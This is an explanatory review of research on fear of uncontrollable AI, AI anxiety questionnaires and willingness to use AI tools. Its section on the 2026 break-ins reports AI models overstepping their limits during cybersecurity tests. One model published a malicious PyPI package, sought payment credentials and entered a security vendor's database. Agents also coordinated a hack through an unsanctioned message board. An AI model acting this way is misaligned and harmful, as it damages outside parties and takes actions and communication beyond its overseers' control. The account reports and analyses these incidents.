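# Fear of uncontrollable AI and willingness to use AI tools

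## What the fear is and how it could affect the use of AI

Fear of uncontrollable AI, or fear of loss of control, is the worry that AI systems may act beyond human direction, resist being stopped or threaten humanity. In 2026, large majorities of Americans express concern about AI. For instance, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports a poll showing concern about its pace of development. Even so, Rainie and Anderson found in *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) that AI use keeps growing.

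These two facts could both be true for several reasons. The growth could come from people who never worried much. Worried people could be using AI, but less than they would if they were calmer. Or worry could have no effect on people's use of AI. National totals cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not show whether the worried people and the users are the same people. That requires studies that measure both fear and AI use in each person, and those studies need clear definitions of both.

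### Separating the fear from its neighbors

Psychologists use the term "AI anxiety" for several fears about AI, which they often measure with a single combined score. A person can have any one of the five fears below without the other four.

| Worry | What the person expects to go wrong | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems act against human direction, or people cannot stop them | How concerned are you about autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity? |
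| Misuse by people | Someone points a working system at a harmful goal | How concerned are you about people using AI to harm humanity? |
| Errors | The system gets something wrong by accident | How worried are you that an AI tool will give you a wrong answer on something important? |
| Privacy | A company, employer or government collects or exposes personal information | How worried are you about what happens to the information you type into an AI tool? |
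| Job replacement | AI takes over one's own work or other people's | "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job" (agree or disagree) |

The questions on control and misuse adapt one from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which interviewers asked respondents which of the two concerned them more. The question on job replacement comes from the 21-item AI Anxiety Scale, as worded in *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*. The questions on errors and privacy are invented examples.

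The wording of a survey question affects whether it measures fear of uncontrollable AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked about concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but a respondent who pictures terrorists designing a virus with AI could answer "very concerned" without believing that AI will ever escape human control. Making people choose whether autonomous agents or human misuse worries them more removes that ambiguity. However, the answer gives only a ranking, so it doesn't distinguish people who are terrified of both from people who are mildly bothered by both.

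An error by an AI system is also different from a loss of control over it. If a diagnostic program misreads a scan, a radiologist can overrule it. Control is at stake when people can no longer overrule the system. In workplace research, "losing control" often means that professionals have less say over their own decisions, which a doctor may resent without expecting AI to endanger humanity.

Existing questionnaires differ in how they categorize fears about AI. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) separate "cybernetic revolt fear", which concerns AI systems acting autonomously or dominating humans, from job-replacement anxiety. However, their "technoparanoia" category combines surveillance and misuse, so a high score could reflect concern about either.

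### Attitude, intention, use and conditional acceptance

An attitude is a lasting tendency to evaluate something favorably or unfavorably. In *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2025) follow a common account that divides attitudes into three parts: beliefs about the thing, emotions toward it, and a tendency to act in certain ways. Attitudes can also differ by field, so the same person may welcome AI in teaching but distrust it in medical diagnosis. Fear of losing control of AI combines a belief with an emotion, and it can be part of an attitude that is favorable overall.

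Intention to use is a self-reported plan. On the standard items, from *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003), people report whether they intend, predict or plan to use a system within a stated number of months. The three-part account of attitude already includes a tendency to act, so attitude and intention scores overlap somewhat by definition, and a strong link between them is less informative than it looks.

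Use is what people do, and researchers can measure it by asking people or by checking a system's logs. The difference between these measures is an old concern in this field. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* replaced self-reported use of an e-mail system with a record of actual use. Use can also differ from intention. An employee who plans to try an AI assistant may never get a license, and one who plans to avoid AI may find it built into the company's word processor. *Going beyond intention* discusses a related criticism, that people's expectation of what they will do may predict use better than their intention does.

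Conditional acceptance is willingness to use AI for some tasks or under some safeguards. For example, a patient might accept an AI reading of an X-ray only if a physician makes the final decision. A yes-or-no question about using AI in medicine would not record that condition, which may be how the patient's fear shows up.

### Two models of how people adopt technology

Much of the research on fear and AI borrows its design from models that predate today's AI. The simpler one is the Technology Acceptance Model, which is built on two beliefs that Davis (1989) set out in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. Perceived usefulness is the belief that a system will improve one's job performance, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it will take little effort. In the model, both beliefs increase people's intention to use the system,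 which in turn makes them more likely to use it. Perceived ease of use also increases perceived usefulness, since a tool that takes less effort is, other things being equal, more useful.

An earlier version of the model placed attitude between the beliefs and intention, but Davis and two coauthors later removed attitude. *Determinants of Perceived Ease of Use* (Venkatesh, 2000) explains that they reasoned people may intend to use a technology they dislike because it is useful. This reasoning, which dates from 1989, is one possible answer to the puzzle about AI.

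Venkatesh then added computer anxiety to the model, early in its chain, defined as apprehension or even fear at the prospect of using a computer. People who haven't tried a new system know little about it, so they judge its difficulty by their general feelings about computers, and anxious people expect it to be hard. They may also find it harder in practice, because some of their attention goes to managing the anxiety instead of doing the task. With experience, they adjust their judgment toward how the system really performs, though their general anxiety still has some influence. Anxiety therefore lowers perceived ease of use, which reduces people's intention to use the system and, in turn, their actual use.

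The larger model is the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT, which Venkatesh and colleagues assembled from eight earlier models. It has four main factors. Dingel, Kleine and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, apply them to software that advises clinicians on individual cases, which makes a convenient illustration:

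- Performance expectancy is the belief that the system will help one do the job better, such as a physician's belief that the software will improve diagnoses.
- Effort expectancy is the belief that the system is easy to use. Software that interrupts the normal routine of a ward would score badly.
- Social influence is the sense that people who matter, such as colleagues or hospital management, think one should use it.
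- Facilitating conditions are the resources and technical support that a person believes to be available.

In UTAUT, the first three factors influence intention, and intention and facilitating conditions influence use. Age, gender, experience, and whether use is voluntary affect the strength of these links. For example, social influence matters more when an employer requires the system and when the user is new to it.

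Venkatesh and colleagues considered including anxiety in UTAUT but left it out, arguing that effort expectancy already captures its influence. They dropped attitude on similar grounds. There are two reasons not to read too much into this. By their own calculation, their initial test had less than an even chance of detecting a small effect, so it could have missed a modest direct influence of anxiety. More importantly, their 2003 anxiety items concern the user's own errors, as in "I hesitate to use the system for fear of making mistakes I cannot correct", and not software that acts on its own.

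Wolfe, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI*, argue for restoring anxiety, attitude and self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to use the technology) to the model. They argue that AI raises fears about displacement, loss of professional control and algorithmic errors, and that these fears operate independently of whether a tool seems useful or easy to use. This is particularly plausible for fear of lost control. Someone can find a chatbot easy to use and still think its successors will escape human direction, so this fear does not appear to work by making the tool seem harder to use. But a single anxiety score would not show which of the three fears was affecting use.

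### Four hypotheses

The most obvious hypothesis is that the fear lowers use. A correlation between the fear and people's intention to use AI in one survey would be weak support. A study would provide much stronger support if logs showed that people with a greater fear of losing control later used AI less than people who had similar other fears and found AI about as useful. An experiment would provide stronger support still if it raised the fear in a randomly chosen group and that group then used AI less than the other participants.

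Alternatively, the fear may change the conditions under which people accept AI without changing how much they use it. Fearful people would then draft letters with AI as often as anyone else, but refuse to let it send payments unsupervised. Testing this requires questions about particular tasks and safeguards. The responses would have to show that people who fear loss of control have a stronger preference for human oversight than others do, since nearly everyone might like having a human in charge.

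Another possibility is that the fear has no effect on AI use. People who worry about privacy can protect themselves by typing less into a chatbot, but people who worry that AI will escape human control gain almost no safety by giving up a writing assistant, because that danger depends on what developers and governments do. They might reasonably vote for regulation and keep using AI tools. Showing that the fear has no effect would require finding a link close to zero in a large sample with good measures, since a small study that fails to find a link would not settle the question.

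Finally, using AI or knowing more about it may change how much people fear it. Venkatesh notes that in social cognitive theory, a psychological account of how people learn and act, anxiety and expectations influence each other. Familiarity could calm people who find the tools clumsy, or alarm those who find them capable. To distinguish this effect from fear lowering use, researchers need to survey the same people more than once, or run experiments that give some participants AI to use and then measure their fear.

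More than one of these explanations can be true. Fear might keep some people away from AI while use reassures those who try it. Either process would produce less fear among heavier users in a single survey.

### The statistics that the studies report

A correlation, written r, describes how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose five office workers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a fear scale and use AI for 10, 6, 8, 4 and 2 hours a week. Their AI use mostly falls as fear rises, so r is −0.9. Correlations between attitudes and behavior are usually much weaker.

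A regression coefficient shows how much AI use tends to rise or fall with each extra point of fear. For the same five workers it is −1.8, or 1.8 fewer hours of use per point. Researchers can add other measures to the regression and hold them constant. If adding job-replacement anxiety shrank the coefficient from −1.8 to −0.3, most of the apparent link would reflect the overlap between the two fears. Many papers report standardized coefficients, written β, so that readers can compare predictors. They use standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread, in place of points and hours.

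Mediation means that one factor affects another through a third. For example, if each point of anxiety lowers perceived ease of use by 0.5 points, and each point of perceived ease raises intention to use AI by 0.4 points among equally anxious people, the indirect effect of anxiety is −0.5 × 0.4, or −0.2. If the total effect is −0.25, the remaining −0.05 comes through other routes. This calculation assumes that anxiety affects perceived ease, which then affects intention, but a single survey cannot confirm that order.

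Moderation means that a third factor changes the strength or direction of a link. Suppose each point of fear goes with two fewer hours of weekly AI use among employees who can choose whether to use it, but fear is unrelated to hours of use among employees whose manager requires it. Whether use is voluntary then moderates the link between fear and use. An analyst who pooled two equally sized and otherwise similar groups would report one fewer hour per point of fear, which is wrong for both groups.

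Reliability is the consistency of a measure. Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic, rises toward 1 as answers to the questions in a scale agree more closely. For k questions with an average correlation of r̄ between them, its standardized form is

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

Alpha alone cannot show that a scale measures one thing. Alpha is 0.80 for four questions with an average correlation of 0.5, but also for twelve questions with an average correlation of only 0.25. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha even if it mixes several distinct fears. *Mental health practitioners' perceptions and adoption intentions of AI-enabled technologies* labels values in the 0.70s acceptable, those in the 0.80s good and those above 0.90 excellent.

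Low reliability also makes real links look weaker. If fear and use truly correlate at −0.30, and the measure of each has a reliability of 0.70, researchers should expect to find a correlation of only about −0.21.

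## How fear of uncontrollable AI became a questionnaire score

Researchers often measure fear of AI with the AI Anxiety Scale, the source of the job-replacement question in the table above. The scale's questions about AI getting out of control belong to a subscale called "sociotechnical blindness". The name comes from a short 2017 paper, which argued that people who feared uncontrollable AI were overlooking something. Whether that is right affects how to interpret a high score. If the fear rests on a misunderstanding, explaining how AI works should reduce it, but if it has some basis, the people with high scores may include some of the best informed.

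### The argument that the fear is misdirected

By 2017 Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others had warned that AI could get out of control. In *AI Anxiety* (2017), Johnson and Verdicchio replied that many of these warnings were alarmist. They used "AI anxiety" to mean only the fear of AI escaping control, a narrower meaning than psychologists give it now, and traced that fear to three errors.

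One error, which Johnson and Verdicchio named sociotechnical blindness, is to overlook the role of people. They argue that a program is only lines of code and affects the world only as part of a larger system of machines, people and institutions. A trading program does nothing until somebody connects it to a stock exchange, and its trades matter only because people want money and the stocks are shares in real companies. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore object to the scenario in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI system improves itself, secretly prepares a plan and then attacks humanity. They compare it to imagining that trading bots keep a stock exchange running after everyone has lost interest in making money.

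Another error is confusion about autonomy. Human autonomy is the capacity to decide and act, and it is why people can be responsible for following rules. Engineers use the same word for simpler properties of machines. A robot vacuum cleaner moves around an apartment in response to its sensors, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo made moves that surprised its creators. Johnson and Verdicchio think that people who hear the word "autonomous" picture a machine with free will and interests of its own, conclude that programming cannot control it, and become afraid.

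Their main example is a chess-playing robot that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined. The robot would kill a person who tried to unplug it, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. It would also rob banks and break into computers, because money and computing power would help it play better chess. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that Omohundro has taken metaphors such as "drive" and "self-protection" literally. They ask "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?", since a robot cannot stab anyone without suitable arms, sensors and software.

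The remaining error is to imagine a future technology without thinking about the steps needed to reach it. Superintelligent AI would require large technical advances and many human decisions about what to fund, build and connect. Those decisions might become more distant from what the system does, but Johnson and Verdicchio insist that people must have made them at some point, so no particular future is inevitable.

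They still see good reasons for anxiety. They write that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control", and that switching it off will be more disruptive as people come to depend on it. They add that developers may be tempted to neglect testing because automation promises such large benefits, and may build AI that serves some people's interests at the expense of others'. They advise readers to "follow the humans", directing their anxiety at the people who invest in AI, design it and decide when it is safe to use.

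This is a good argument about responsibility but a weaker one against fear of losing control, because people can make every decision that leads to a system and still be unable to control it afterward. Engineers design every part of a nuclear reactor, for instance, but it can still melt down while they are trying to stop it.

The reply to Omohundro has a similar gap, because his reasoning does not depend on the robot having anything like a human drive. A program that searches widely for steps that make winning more likely could select getting money as a step if money makes winning more likely. In 2017 there was little evidence about whether real AI systems select steps like this.

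### The break-ins of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of information, the flag, from a target machine. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was misconfigured and left the internet open.

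The most serious incident involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. A document in the exercise mentioned that a user at the fictional target company would periodically install a certain Python package. Nobody had registered a package under that name on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model set out to publish a malicious package there and wait for the target to install it. It needed an email address to register on PyPI, and it looked for a phone number to get that address. Phone numbers cost money, so it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency.

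When that failed, the model found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, and it published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security vendors that scan new packages for threats. One vendor's scanner leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

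This is uncomfortably close to the chess robot. Nobody gave the model the goal of getting money or breaking into a security company, but it did both, or tried to, as steps toward the flag. The answer to the question about the knife is also less reassuring than it seemed in 2017, because the model could do harm without arms or sensors. It needed only an internet connection that somebody had accidentally left open and credentials that it found along the way.

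A defender of Johnson and Verdicchio could respond that the model was misinformed and that whoever misconfigured the test was at fault. Anthropic leaned toward this view at first. When *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three of the four incidents in July 2026, the company considered them closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was simulated.

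By September Anthropic had changed its mind, largely because of experiments in which its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record after editing what the model saw:

- At the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.
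- When a line of output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.
- A reminder to leave out-of-scope systems alone stopped the model in 90% of runs if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic warns that the model's behavior with edited records may not represent its behavior in the original situation. Still, if the model had only been misinformed, it should have changed its behavior when the evidence changed. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue, and that its behavior was reckless.

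Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack once it worked out that the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns.

The four incidents are clear evidence that AI systems can act beyond human direction, which is one part of the fear. Anthropic wanted its models to find a flag in a simulated network, not to attack PyPI. But the prompts did not specify which systems were in scope, so the models violated an obvious intention more than an explicit rule. The incidents provide no evidence that the models resisted being stopped. Anthropic found no attempts to conceal actions or evade oversight, and no goals beyond the assigned task. In some cases, the models tried to stop the task themselves.

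That assessment comes from Anthropic, which built the models and has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two other cases from 2026 also make the four incidents less reassuring. Each model worked alone in the cases Anthropic assessed, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes several OpenAI agents that coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, over multiple days. The agents coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board.

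The other case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration mistake cannot explain those actions.

Johnson and Verdicchio's point about responsibility still holds, because Anthropic's account includes human errors and choices. A partner misconfigured a test, the prompts set no limits, and the models were deliberately run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests. Anthropic had also trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released a version trained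 without those tasks, in part because employees found that version much more usable. The company now calls this a mistake that probably made the model's behavior worse.

Someone could know about all these human decisions and still reasonably worry that AI systems will do harmful things that nobody chose. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that AI acts through human institutions, but in the PyPI case those institutions spread the problem, because security vendors had set up machines to install new packages automatically. The incidents fit their warning about inadequately bounded AI much better than their suggestion that fear of autonomous AI comes from taking a metaphor literally. This doesn't show that Bostrom's scenario is likely, but it does mean that someone who agrees that AI could get out of control may be describing events that have already happened on a small scale.

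### From a thinking error to a subscale

In 2019, Wang and Wang developed the AI Anxiety Scale with a sample of 301 people. According to Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, Wang and Wang drew on research into technophobia, older questionnaires about anxiety toward computers and robots, and Johnson and Verdicchio's three errors. Respondents rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and researchers add up the ratings for a total between 21 and 147. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* gives the number of statements in each subscale. The descriptions below paraphrase the German version.

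| Subscale | Statements | What people say they are afraid of |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning to use AI or how it works, taking a class, reading a manual, failing to keep up |
| Job replacement | 6 | AI replacing people or their jobs; people becoming dependent, lazier or worse at reasoning |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Misuse, various problems, AI getting out of control, robots becoming autonomous |
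| AI configuration | 3 | Humanlike AI, such as humanoid robots |

The labels don't reliably describe the statements they cover. Half of the job-replacement statements are about dependence, laziness or declining mental skills, which people can worry about without expecting anyone to lose a job. "AI configuration" sounds technical but covers unease about humanlike machines.

The four statements on sociotechnical blindness are, in substance:

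- I am afraid that someone may misuse AI.
- I am afraid of various problems that AI may bring.
- I am afraid that AI may get out of control and malfunction.
- I am afraid that AI may lead to robots becoming autonomous.

None of these is a measure of sociotechnical blindness as Johnson and Verdicchio defined it. Their companion paper, *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), says it hides the essential role of humans at every stage of an AI system's design and deployment. Researchers might test for it by asking people whether they agree that AI systems could keep running for years without anyone maintaining them. The subscale is named after this error but measures how afraid people are, and Johnson and Verdicchio proposed the error as a cause of that fear.

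The misuse statement shows the mismatch, because anyone who fears misuse of AI is thinking about people. A reader who followed Johnson and Verdicchio's advice and began to worry about the people behind AI would therefore score higher for "blindness".

Later researchers have described the subscale in several incompatible ways. Hajek and colleagues call it a fear that comes from a limited understanding of how AI depends on humans, and add that it expresses fear of AI sidelining people. *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students* describes it as a concern that AI may distort relationships between humans and machines. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a review that combines results from several studies, describes it as a lack of knowledge about AI applications.

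Papers differ even on which statements belong to the sociotechnical blindness subscale. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* lists three statements instead of four and places fear of malfunction under AI configuration. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives fear of becoming dependent on AI as an example of sociotechnical blindness, although that statement belongs with job replacement. Readers who see only the subscale's name in a results table could easily misunderstand which statements participants responded to.

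### The same score for different fears

The larger problem for studying fear of uncontrollable AI is that one score combines fear of misuse with fear of losing control. Suppose Maria works in a bank and spends her days dealing with fraudsters who clone customers' voices with AI. Suppose Tom has read about the break-ins and worries about what more capable models will do, but he thinks the police can handle criminals.

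| Statement | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Someone may misuse AI | 7 | 1 |
| AI may bring various problems | 5 | 3 |
| AI may get out of control and malfunction | 2 | 6 |
| AI may lead to robots becoming autonomous | 2 | 6 |
| **Subscale score** | **16** | **16** |

Maria might let an AI agent manage her calendar but refuse to trust any voice on the phone. Tom might do the reverse. Researchers who recorded only the subscale score would count them as equally fearful and could not discover that their fears lead to different behavior.

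Even the out-of-control statement is ambiguous, because it also mentions malfunction. People could agree with it because they expect AI to make ordinary errors or because they expect it to act against its operators. The statement about various problems could cover almost anything, including privacy.

The total score is even less informative. Only the statements about AI getting out of control and robots becoming autonomous clearly concern loss of control. Moving from the lowest to the highest rating on both would raise the total by 12 points, out of a possible rise of 126. Doing the same on the eight statements about learning would raise it by 48. Someone who is anxious only about learning to use AI can therefore have a much higher "AI anxiety" score than someone who is terrified only of AI escaping human control.

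### High reliability does not settle the matter

The scale performs very well on Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistical measure of consistency. In *Reliability generalization of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale*, Yıldırım, Gündüz and Şahin (2026) pooled alpha values from 15 studies with 4,975 participants and found an alpha of 0.949 for the 21 statements. For an adapted version, the pooled alpha was 0.878, based on 10 studies with 3,407 participants. Alpha for the original scale differed significantly between countries and between fields of study but was generally high.

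With 21 statements, though, the scale is long enough to reach a high alpha even if it mixes several fears. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the scale measures four unrelated fears, so that answers correlate at 0.80 within each subscale and not at all between subscales. The average correlation over all 210 pairs of statements is then about 0.20, which gives a standardized alpha of 0.84, a value many researchers would call good. If answers in different subscales instead correlate at a modest 0.36, alpha rises to 0.949, the same as the pooled figure.

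Real data show the same thing. Hajek and colleagues gave the German version to 3,270 adults in January 2025, a far larger and broader sample than most earlier ones. Alpha for the whole scale was 0.97, yet factor analysis, which examines how answers group together, supported four separate factors in the same data. *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students* reports an alpha of 0.923 for the whole scale but only 0.473 for the learning subscale. In that sample, answers to the eight learning statements, more than a third of the questionnaire, were only weakly related to one another, and the overall alpha did not reflect this.

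People's answers to the scale's questions may correlate partly for reasons that have little to do with AI. In the German survey, people with higher AI anxiety also reported more symptoms of general anxiety (r = 0.34) and depression (r = 0.32). These correlations are moderate, so the scale doesn't just measure general anxiety. But if generally anxious people are slower to try new things, a study could find that people with higher AI anxiety use AI less, even if no particular fear about AI is the cause.

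The sociotechnical-blindness subscale is a little more credible than the total score. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* reports that its alpha was 0.917 in Wang and Wang's original study. With only four statements, that implies an average correlation of about 0.73 between them. Most people who worry about misuse also worry about loss of control, so people as different as Maria and Tom are probably uncommon.

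However, fear of misuse and fear of lost control could have different effects even if they often occur together. With a correlation of 0.73, nearly half of the variation in one fear is unrelated to the other. If only fear of misuse were linked to lower use of AI, the combined score would still be correlated with lower use. Researchers who already have people's answers to the scale could check for this by analyzing the misuse and out-of-control statements separately.

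## Can fear of lost control be told apart from fear of job loss?

Someone who fears that AI will escape human control may also fear that it will take people's jobs. If the two fears always occurred together, a link between fear of lost control and lower use of AI could be due to fear of job loss, and researchers could not tell from a survey. They can separate the effects of the two fears only if enough people have one without the other.

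### A survey that measured both

The survey by Uğur and Dursun provides the most direct evidence. In 2024 the two researchers, who work at Sakarya University in Türkiye, recruited 1,151 adults through mailing lists, social media and paper questionnaires. Participants rated 63 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered nine dimensions, three of which matter most here:

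| Dimension | Statements | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-replacement anxiety | 6 | "AI technologies will lead to widespread job losses." | 2.88 |
| Fear of a machine revolt | 3 | "AI may one day act against human control." | 3.03 |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | "People often overlook the societal consequences of AI." | 3.41 |

The other six were general AI anxiety, fear of surveillance and misuse, fear of new technology, discomfort interacting with AI, confidence with technology, and interest in learning about AI.

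In this survey, Uğur and Dursun give "sociotechnical blindness" yet another meaning, a sense that society neglects the risks of AI, so fear of a machine revolt is the better measure of fear of lost control. But the example statement for machine revolt is a prediction, and someone could agree with it calmly. The example statement on jobs is also a prediction, and it concerns the labor market rather than the respondent's own job.

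Uğur and Dursun used factor analysis to check whether people answered as though fear of lost control and fear of job loss were separate. This method finds groups of statements that people answer in similar ways and treats each group as a sign of an underlying "factor", such as worry about jobs. The published figures imply that the average correlation was about 0.42 between two job statements and about 0.88 between two revolt statements, but only about 0.29 between a job statement and a revolt statement. When answers agree more within groups than between them, factor analysis tends to put the groups on separate factors.

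The researchers looked for groups of statements that 806 participants answered in similar ways, then checked the result on the other 345. All nine dimensions, including job fear and revolt fear, came out as separate factors, and no statement belonged strongly to more than one.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the statements came from existing questionnaires that already treated many of these dimensions as separate. The three revolt statements also have an average correlation of 0.88, so they are close to being one question asked three times, and near-duplicates tend to form their own group whatever else a survey contains. Some of the published statistics are also inconsistent with each other. A preliminary test has 190 degrees of freedom, which is right for 20 statements, but 63 statements would give 1,953.

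The correlation between people's scores on the two fears is more informative, and at 0.417 it is one of the strongest that Uğur and Dursun report. If scores follow a bell curve, about 64 of every 100 people with above-average job fear also have above-average fear of a revolt, compared with 50 if the fears were unrelated. The other 36 have below-average fear of a revolt. Measurement error explains little of this mismatch, since correcting for it raises the correlation only to about 0.47.

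The true link between job fear and revolt fear could be even weaker. In the same data, interest in learning about AI, a measure of openness, had a surprising correlation of 0.609 with general AI anxiety, possibly because some participants tend to agree with any survey statement. That tendency would also inflate the correlation between the two fears.

### Who has which fear

In Uğur and Dursun's survey, women scored 0.15 points higher than men on fear of a revolt, while men scored 0.11 points higher on job-replacement anxiety. The researchers treat both gaps as exploratory because neither was statistically significant after a correction for comparing men and women on nine dimensions. The correction requires stronger evidence for each gap because nine independent tests at the usual threshold have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

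However, the correction applies to each gender gap separately. A better test of whether the two fears differ is whether their gender gaps differ. Because the gaps run in opposite directions, the evidence for this is much stronger. The published figures imply a t statistic of about 3.8, which chance alone would produce in fewer than one in a thousand surveys. The difference is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but a single underlying worry about AI could not easily produce it.

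Experience with AI separates the fears less clearly. Among the 558 participants who used AI, those with four to five years of use scored 0.32 points higher on job-replacement anxiety than those with a year or less. Those with six or more years scored 0.61 points higher on fear of a revolt than the newest users. Only the result for job fear survived the correction, but years of use accounted for nearly the same share of the variation in both fears, about 2.5% for job fear and 2.2% for revolt fear. Only 55 people had used AI for six years or more by 2024, and they started well before ChatGPT, so they are unusual in other ways too.

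Neither fear was clearly more common among people who did not use AI. Users scored 0.13 points higher than non-users on job-replacement anxiety, but this difference was not significant after the correction, and the groups did not differ significantly on fear of a revolt. Age groups did not differ significantly on any dimension.

A much smaller study suggests another difference between the two fears. In *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse*, Lemay, Basnet and Doleck surveyed 65 students at a US college about their readiness for new technology. Students with stronger traits that favor adopting technology were more anxious on only one subscale, which other papers call sociotechnical blindness. Those with stronger traits that discourage adoption had more anxiety of every kind, including about jobs. The sample is small, so this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that some people who fear losing control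 of AI are technology enthusiasts.

### Where loss of control falls among eight fears

Li and Huang drew up a different list in *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety based on the integrated fear acquisition theory* (2020). Using 494 questionnaires, they confirmed a model with eight factors, which Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, names as follows:

- privacy violations
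- biased behavior by AI
- job replacement
- learning to use AI
- existential risk
- ethical violations
- artificial consciousness
- lack of transparency

None of these is called loss of control. Existential risk comes closest, since Jo connects it with uncertainty about whether AI can stay under human control. But the fears differ, because people could expect AI to escape control and cause serious damage without expecting it to threaten humanity's survival. Fear of artificial consciousness is less similar, since a system could become uncontrollable without being conscious.

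Jo regroups the eight factors into five categories, one of which has "loss of control" in its name. That category contains privacy, bias and lack of transparency, and concerns AI systems that monitor people or make unexplained decisions about them. Existential risk is a separate category, so fear of uncontrollable AI falls mostly outside the "loss of control" category.

Li and Huang also propose that people acquire these fears in four ways: direct experience with AI, seeing others harmed by it, information from the media and elsewhere, and a basic unease about something unfamiliar. Each way corresponds to two factors. Jo lists the factors and the ways in what looks like matching order. If so, people learn to fear job replacement by seeing what happens to others, and existential risk by reading and hearing about it. News of layoffs at a friend's company would then increase fear of job replacement,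 and a documentary about AI takeover would increase fear of existential risk.

Comparing twins is another way to look for separate causes. *Born to Fear the Machine?* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) gave the AI Anxiety Scale to 162 pairs of Chinese twins. Scores for sociotechnical blindness correlated at 0.43 in identical twins and 0.09 in fraternal twins, and the researchers attribute 28% of the variation in these scores to genes. For job replacement, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.16, which are too close to show a genetic influence. But the margins of error are wide, so the two fears could still be equally heritable.

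### More overlap on the AI Anxiety Scale

The two fears are harder to separate with the AI Anxiety Scale. Stănescu and Romașcanu (2024), in *The influence of AI Anxiety and Neuroticism in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, gave it to 197 people, 165 of them women and most around 20 years old. Scores for job replacement and sociotechnical blindness correlated at 0.713, so about 75 of every 100 people with above-average scores on one subscale would also be above average on the other. This may be partly because both subscales include broad worries about what AI will do to society. Still, factor analysis usually supports treating the subscales as separate, as it did among the music students in *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*.

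Stănescu and Romașcanu also measured attitudes to AI with four statements, such as one that AI is positive for humanity. Their abstract and their results section give different correlations between anxiety and attitude:

| Anxiety score | Abstract | Results section |
|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical blindness | −0.302 | −0.208 |
| Job replacement | −0.257 | −0.178 |
| AI configuration | −0.256 | −0.166 |
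| Learning | −0.152 | −0.007 |
| Whole scale | −0.286 | −0.151 |

The results section is more credible, because the paper's regression also implies a correlation of −0.151 for the whole scale. In both versions, sociotechnical blindness is most strongly linked with a negative attitude, followed by job replacement. This order is not enough to conclude that fear of lost control does more to turn people against AI than fear of job loss does.

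The sample of 197 people is far too small to tell the two fears apart. The two correlations in the abstract differ by 0.045, and the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −0.06 to 0.15, taking into account that both correlations come from the same people. Fear of job replacement could therefore have the stronger link. The gap in the results section is even smaller, at 0.030, and just as uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.045, researchers would need about 2,000 participants.

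The gap between sociotechnical blindness and learning anxiety in the results section is larger, at 0.20, and its interval, from about 0.06 to 0.35, excludes zero. So worry about what AI will do seems to matter more for attitudes than worry about learning to use it, at least among young Romanian women.

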